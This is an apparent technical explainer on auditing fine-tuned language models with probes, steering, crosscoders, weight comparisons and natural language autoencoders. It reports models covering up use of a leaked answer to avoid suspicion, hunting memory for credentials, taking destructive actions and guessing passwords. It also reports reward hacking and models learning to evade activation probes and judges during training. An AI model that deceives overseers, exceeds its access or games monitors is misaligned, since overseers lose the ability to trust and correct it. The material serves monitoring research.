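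In another transcript, the timing of feature activity helps distinguish an accident from misconduct. The model was not supposed to read certain database records, but it wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating and having privileged information fired once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked answer and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion, while features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. The first cheating signal may only have reflected that the model had seen the answer. The signals during the cover-up are better evidence of misconduct because they coincided with the action.

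An auditor can also check whether a concept is firing in the wrong context by running the reference model on the same transcript and subtracting its score from the trained model's. If both models respond equally, the text itself may be activating the concept. If only the trained model responds strongly, training has probably changed when the concept fires. This comparison can find a routing change that an ordinary threshold would miss.

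Steering can give misleading answers about whether a concept drives an action. In a third Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials, and a feature for unsafe and risky code fired repeatedly. Strengthening the feature strongly suppressed the search rather than encouraging it, because the model more often recognized the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also suppressed the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. An auditor who recorded only whether the search stopped would miss this difference. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the action and its wrongness, so a weak signal may lead the model to consider the action while a strong one triggers a refusal.

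Anthropic's more recent scoring uses a stricter standard than presence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the rule from the card for Mythos 5.2. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more requires internal evidence that connects the state to a particular choice or action. By that standard, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts. This is still a judge's reading of the evidence, and establishing that the awareness caused the choice would take an intervention.

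### Breaking the correlation in the input

One way to test what a monitor detects is to change the input so that the concept no longer appears together with the features that usually accompany it. Suppose a monitor learned from examples in which every cheating run also included talk about tests. The table shows how a monitor that detects cheating and one that detects talk about tests would each respond to a balanced set.

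| Run | Monitor for cheating | Monitor for talk about tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and talks about tests | Alarm | Alarm |
| Cheats without talking about tests | Alarm | No alarm |
| Honest, talks about tests | No alarm | Alarm |
| Honest, doesn't talk about tests | No alarm | No alarm |

Both monitors would classify all the original examples correctly, but the second would be right only half the time on the balanced set. The second row needs hacks without the usual vocabulary, such as hard-coded answers with neutral variable names. An auditor could build the third row by asking the model to repair a test that is actually broken.

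A small experiment from November 2026 suggests another useful input. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models an opportunity to cheat and added one sentence to the prompt stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and the experiment tested the models' behaviour, not a monitor.

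But the same sentence could help distinguish a monitor that detects cheating from one that responds to talk about testing. The sentence adds talk about testing and removes most of Fable 5.2's cheating, so a monitor that detects cheating should raise fewer alarms when the sentence is present. If a monitor raises more, it is probably responding to the talk about testing.

### Swapping activations

Changing the input can show what a monitor responds to, but not whether the model uses that signal. For this, an auditor can swap the signal between two runs of the same task, one that ends in a hack and one that doesn't. Both runs should stop just before the decision, at comparable positions. If d is the monitor's direction, with length 1, the swap changes the honest run's activation to

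h′ = h_honest + (h_hack·d − h_honest·d) d

The swap gives the honest run the hacking run's score along d and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. If the honest run scores 1 and the hacking run scores 6, the swap adds 5d. The auditor then lets the model continue many times and counts the hacks. The auditor also makes the opposite swap, from the honest run into the hacking one.

If hacking becomes more common in the first case and less common in the second, the signal probably contributes to the decision. Swaps between two honest runs and swaps along random directions are controls. The resampling tests on the maze agent and the interchange tests on gate heads used similar logic.

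Swapping is safer than adding an arbitrary amount of d because both scores come from real runs. But like other interventions, it can activate a hidden pathway or miss a second copy of the information.

### Concepts missing from the list

The concept that drives a fault may not be one that an auditor would think to monitor. To study destructive actions such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before the action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them, with different directions strengthened or weakened. Strengthening directions for emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, too, positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless deliberation.

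Sometimes nobody has listed the behaviour as one to catch. During training of Mythos 5.1, some computer-use tasks showed a login screen but gave the model no credentials, and so rewarded it for guessing common passwords. Anthropic found this through manual review. Automated classifiers had trouble identifying what counted as a hack in such complex environments. An activation monitor would face the same difficulty, because before fitting the probe, someone has to decide whether to label password guessing as hacking.

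### Training against the monitor

Penalizing whatever the monitor flags can teach a model to avoid detection, as it did in Ward and colleagues' number puzzles. Wong and colleagues studied how this happens in Qwen3-4B, using programming problems with the same test-rewriting loophole that Wu and Tang used. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, and most runs still ended in reward hacking when they penalized answers flagged by a probe or a larger language model.

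The model evaded the probe in two stages. First it found hacks that the probe had never detected well, which the researchers call *semantic evasion*. Only after hacking had become common did it learn *representation evasion*, in which its activations changed so that the same text received a lower score. They measured this second change as

drift = probe score on the trained model − probe score on the original model

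for the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drift was −0.24. The penalty was an ordinary reward, so the model received no direct information about how the probe worked.

The language-model judge had different weaknesses. It was somewhat more likely to miss hacks that came with explanations, and these explanations became more common during training. Blocks of explanation after the code appeared in 5 per cent of hacks without a monitor and in 29 per cent with the judge. The correlations with the judge's errors were small, so no single trick explains most of the evasion.

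Training the probe on examples of the exact hack helped, but the benefit didn't fully generalize to new seeds. Wong and colleagues fitted a new probe to answers from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, no run ended in hacking and the drift was zero. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32. These models had learned to lower their probe scores even though hacking had not taken over, so a low hacking rate doesn't guarantee that the monitor still works.

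The pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70 or 90 per cent accuracy, these did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to produce the kind of answer that a probe consistently misses, but random errors have no pattern for it to exploit. Frequent or heavy penalties reduced hacking more but also encouraged evasion. Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor.

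Testing a monitor only on old examples can miss its failures on new ones. Qu replayed 553 labelled answers through models trained with probe-based rewards, and the original probe still flagged nearly all the hacks. Hacking also stayed low during training. But the replay used answers that the researcher supplied, not new ones that the trained models wrote, so it could not detect semantic evasion.

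Anthropic never used feature activations directly as a training signal for Mythos Preview, which removed the direct incentive to evade the monitor, though it sometimes fixed problems the monitor revealed. If developers do train against a probe, they should label a sample of the trained model's own answers and fit a second probe to them. If the new probe detects hacks that the old one misses, the model still encodes the difference between hacking and honest answers, but the old probe's direction no longer captures it.

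## How can a feature that nobody was looking for be found?

An auditor can't fit a probe for a feature that nobody has named, but can compare the model with its reference model and examine the differences. Researchers now compare activations and weights this way, or have a second model describe the activations in words. These methods are good at producing candidates but much worse at showing that a candidate is new rather than an old feature firing on new inputs.

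### What an old dictionary leaves out

An SAE trained on the reference model has no direction for a feature that fine-tuning adds. If the new feature has direction n and strength b(x), the activations become

h(x) ≈ Σ_k a_k(x)d_k + b(x)n

Old directions that overlap with n may absorb part of the new term, making some old features appear to have become stronger. The rest of the term ends up in the reconstruction error.

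A rise in that error can therefore be a sign of a new feature, though the average barely changes if the feature is rare. If the squared error is normally about 4 and the new feature adds 100 on one token in 10,000, the average rises only to 4.01, but the error on that token is 26 times its usual size. It is better to sort tokens by how much the error grew between the two models and read the text around the largest increases. Some of these increases will have another cause, because an unusual mixture of old features can also be hard to reconstruct.

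The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds also depend on the text used to train it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) discusses a model that was trained on synthetic documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, and then learned to exploit those biases. In earlier work, AI agents using an SAE could uncover this motive when the SAE's training text included those documents, but not when it left them out. Fraser-Taliente's team trained an SAE on generic text and found a feature for one of the model's odd habits, putting chocolate in recipes, but not one for the idea of reward-model bias that connected the habits.

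### One set of strengths, two decoders

Fixed-SAE Track gets around part of this problem by pooling activations from all checkpoints, but a feature then has to have the same direction in every one. A *crosscoder*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, removes that restriction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the version used for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Both models read the same text. An encoder turns their two activation vectors into a single set of feature strengths a_k(x), and each model has its own decoder to rebuild its activations from them (leaving out a constant term):

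h_before(x) ≈ Σ_k a_k(x)d_k,before

h_after(x) ≈ Σ_k a_k(x)d_k,after

Training minimizes the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small:

λ Σ_k a_k(x)(‖d_k,before‖ + ‖d_k,after‖)

A feature that both models use needs a direction of reasonable length in each decoder. If only the fine-tuned model uses it, a direction in the other decoder adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it towards zero. The *relative decoder norm* measures this:

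R_k = ‖d_k,after‖ / (‖d_k,before‖ + ‖d_k,after‖)

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature. A value near 1 suggests that fine-tuning added the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

### Shared features that look new

Minder and colleagues found that the penalty can drive R_k to 1 for features that both models have. This can happen in two ways.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and contributes a vector of length s to a model's activations. With λ = 1, the best decoder length b minimizes (s − b)² + b, so b is s − 0.5, or zero if s is below 0.5. If s is 0.4 in the reference model and 2 in the fine-tuned one, the decoder lengths are 0 and 1.5, and R_k is 1. The feature therefore looks new in the crosscoder, although training only made it five times as strong.

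The second is splitting, in which one shared feature is learned as two separate features, one for each model. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds a_k(1 + 1) = 2a_k to the sum in the penalty. Two separate features add the same amount, a_k + a_k. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared version, and the researchers did find pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

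Minder and colleagues check for both faults by taking a feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and computing the multiple β of it that best fits each model's activations. The ratio β_before/β_after is close to 0 if the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model and close to 1 if both models contain it equally. In a test on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, and most of them failed the check.

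The proposed correction replaces the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the nk strongest feature activations and sets the others to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink useful directions towards zero length. It also discourages splitting one feature into two, because both would count towards the limit. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed the check.

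They also appeared to matter for behaviour. The researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Adding the higher-norm half reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50 per cent near the start of an answer, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. The chat-only features included one for requests for harmful instructions and one for false statements by the user.

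Two weaknesses remain. Over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as all its features together, so the crosscoder could still be missing a lot. The second weakness bears directly on routing, because Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires under different conditions.

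A crosscoder can make an old feature look new because both models share a single strength a_k(x) for each feature. Suppose a "cow" feature begins to fire on empty pasture after fine-tuning. On a pasture photograph, its strength should be zero for the reference model and positive for the fine-tuned one, which a shared strength can't represent. The crosscoder can fit the data by adding a separate pasture feature with no direction in the reference decoder, and this looks just like a new feature. An auditor can test for this by searching a wide range of inputs for any that make the reference model's activations point strongly along d_k,after. If photographs of cows do, the feature is an old one.

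### Comparing models from different companies

Crosscoders can also compare models that have no common ancestor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary into features of the first model, features of the second, and shared features. In the first two parts, the decoder for the other model is fixed at zero, so researchers no longer have to judge the norm afterwards. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually produced more false positives too.

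They then compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. One feature in Qwen controlled whether answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and one in Llama produced claims of American superiority. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect features like these, but not the one they found in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to supply copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up.

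Most of the model-specific features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. The results also varied with the random seed. All three runs found the broad party-line feature, but only two found the one for American superiority. In preliminary tests, the method had trouble when one model was fine-tuned from the other, the case that matters most for misgeneralization.

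A model-specific feature may represent a concept that the other model also has. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity by translating a feature's direction into the other model's activation space with a fitted linear map, then steering both models and comparing the results. The party-line feature got the highest possible exclusivity score. But failed steering doesn't prove that a feature is absent, so the score doesn't show whether the feature is new or the models differ in readout. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that Llama may well know what alignment with the party is.

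### Averages over unrelated text

A much simpler comparison works surprisingly well on narrowly trained models. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in a middle layer:

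δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j)

They inserted δ_j into a prompt that makes the model name what an activation represents, which produced a list of words. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ_j. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the list included "Culinary". When the steered model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it gave instructions for baking a cake.

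The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent without access to the activations did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The first agent gave a largely correct account of the specific details for only 30 per cent of the models.

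The same paper warns that these models are unrealistically easy to audit. Each model's training examples all had the same subject, so the model could reduce its error by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the difference, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. Mixing in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text was enough to make the agents fail. Broad training to follow instructions left little or no trace. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial chat model should therefore not be reassured.

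The method may often find a firing change. In the comments on the blog version of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, one of the researchers reports that steering the original model with the difference made it write scientific documents about cake baking, but without the false facts. The original model evidently had the baking feature already. The average did not capture whatever encodes the false facts.

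### Comparing the weights

An average over ordinary text will also miss a feature that fires only on a rare trigger. Comparing weights directly avoids this problem, because the weights that respond to the trigger have changed whether or not it appears in the text. *Watch the Weights* (2025) applies singular value decomposition to the weight update ΔW, as Deng and colleagues did for reward hacking. The main output directions serve as monitors, flagging inputs whose activations align unusually well with them, and can also be used for steering. The auditor needs neither the training data nor a guess about the behaviour.

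In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) went on to translate such directions into words. They multiplied each direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at the direction's layer affects the last layer on average, then applied the model's output layer to get a ranking of tokens. In versions of Qwen3.5-4B with an implanted trigger, the best variant of this method placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Computing that score requires knowing the right word, but a real auditor would have to pick it out from unrelated words in the lists for every layer.

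The most useful check by Petrowitsch and colleagues was a comparison with control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method, which ranks tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the models with the hidden behaviour. The method had found something the models learned to respond to during fine-tuning, which isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers also found that no single method, whether based on weights, activations or outputs, worked in every case.

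As in the study by Deng and colleagues, a change in the weights doesn't show that a feature is new. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) sets a more ambitious task, in which a system receives two models and has to answer any plain-language question about how they differ. The tests so far have used simple differences that one question can cover.

### Describing activations in words

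All of these methods leave someone to interpret a direction or a list of words. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces sentences instead. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation vector h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ(z). Training minimizes the average of

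‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which kept the descriptions in ordinary prose. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training.

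The method has found causes that nobody had suspected. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to answer, and often before anything in the question suggested it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which only the questions had been translated into English.

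Anthropic also tested NLAs on the model that exploits reward-model biases, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits without access to its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

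This NLA was trained only on generic text, so the concept could not have come from that text. But both of its halves started as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on text about the invented study. An NLA copied from the reference model might be unable to describe something that fine-tuning added, just as an old dictionary has no direction for it. The layer also mattered, since an NLA at a later layer described individual habits and never mentioned reward models.

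### False explanations

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true statement tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

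An auditor can catch false statements about the text by reading it, but has no such check for statements about what the model is planning or what it believes about its grader. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain.

Steering can partly test a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, though the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

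The method takes a lot of compute, which limits how widely it can be used. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. The researchers consider anything much longer impractical, which rules out reading every step of a training run. They also say a model may be unable to put some of its features into words, such as an implanted trigger.

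*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that monitoring activations has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, an auditor can best treat a tool's description as a lead. After using it to name the concept, the auditor can build contrasting examples, fit a probe to them and test both models with the probe.

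### Matching the method to the failure

Comparing a model with a reference model can reveal a feature that training erased, because the reference still has it, but not an intended feature that neither model ever formed. If two versions of a cow classifier both rely on the grass and neither encodes the animal, comparing them won't show that the animal feature is missing. To discover that, the auditor has to work out from the task which property the right answer depends on, then test for that property directly.

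| Failure | Method | What it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing change | Probe for a named concept, run on both models | Labelled examples and the reference model | Concepts that nobody listed |
| Firing change | Average activation difference on unrelated text | Both models and ordinary text | Rare triggers and broad fine-tuning |
| Readout change | Refit on balanced data, then ablation | Examples in which the core and spurious features disagree | Features that the auditor didn't think to separate |
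| Readout change or new feature | Weight comparison | Both sets of weights, with the same architecture | Can't tell a fault from harmless learning |
| New feature | Reconstruction error of an old SAE | The SAE and both models' activations | New directions that old features can imitate |
| New feature | Crosscoder with BatchTopK | Both models' activations on the same varied text | Mistakes old features on new inputs for new ones |
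| New feature | Natural language autoencoder | The model's activations and a lot of computing power | False explanations, and features the model can't verbalize |
| Missing feature | Probes at every layer, then a test of relearning speed | Labelled examples of the intended property and an untrained baseline | A feature stored in an unexpected form looks missing |
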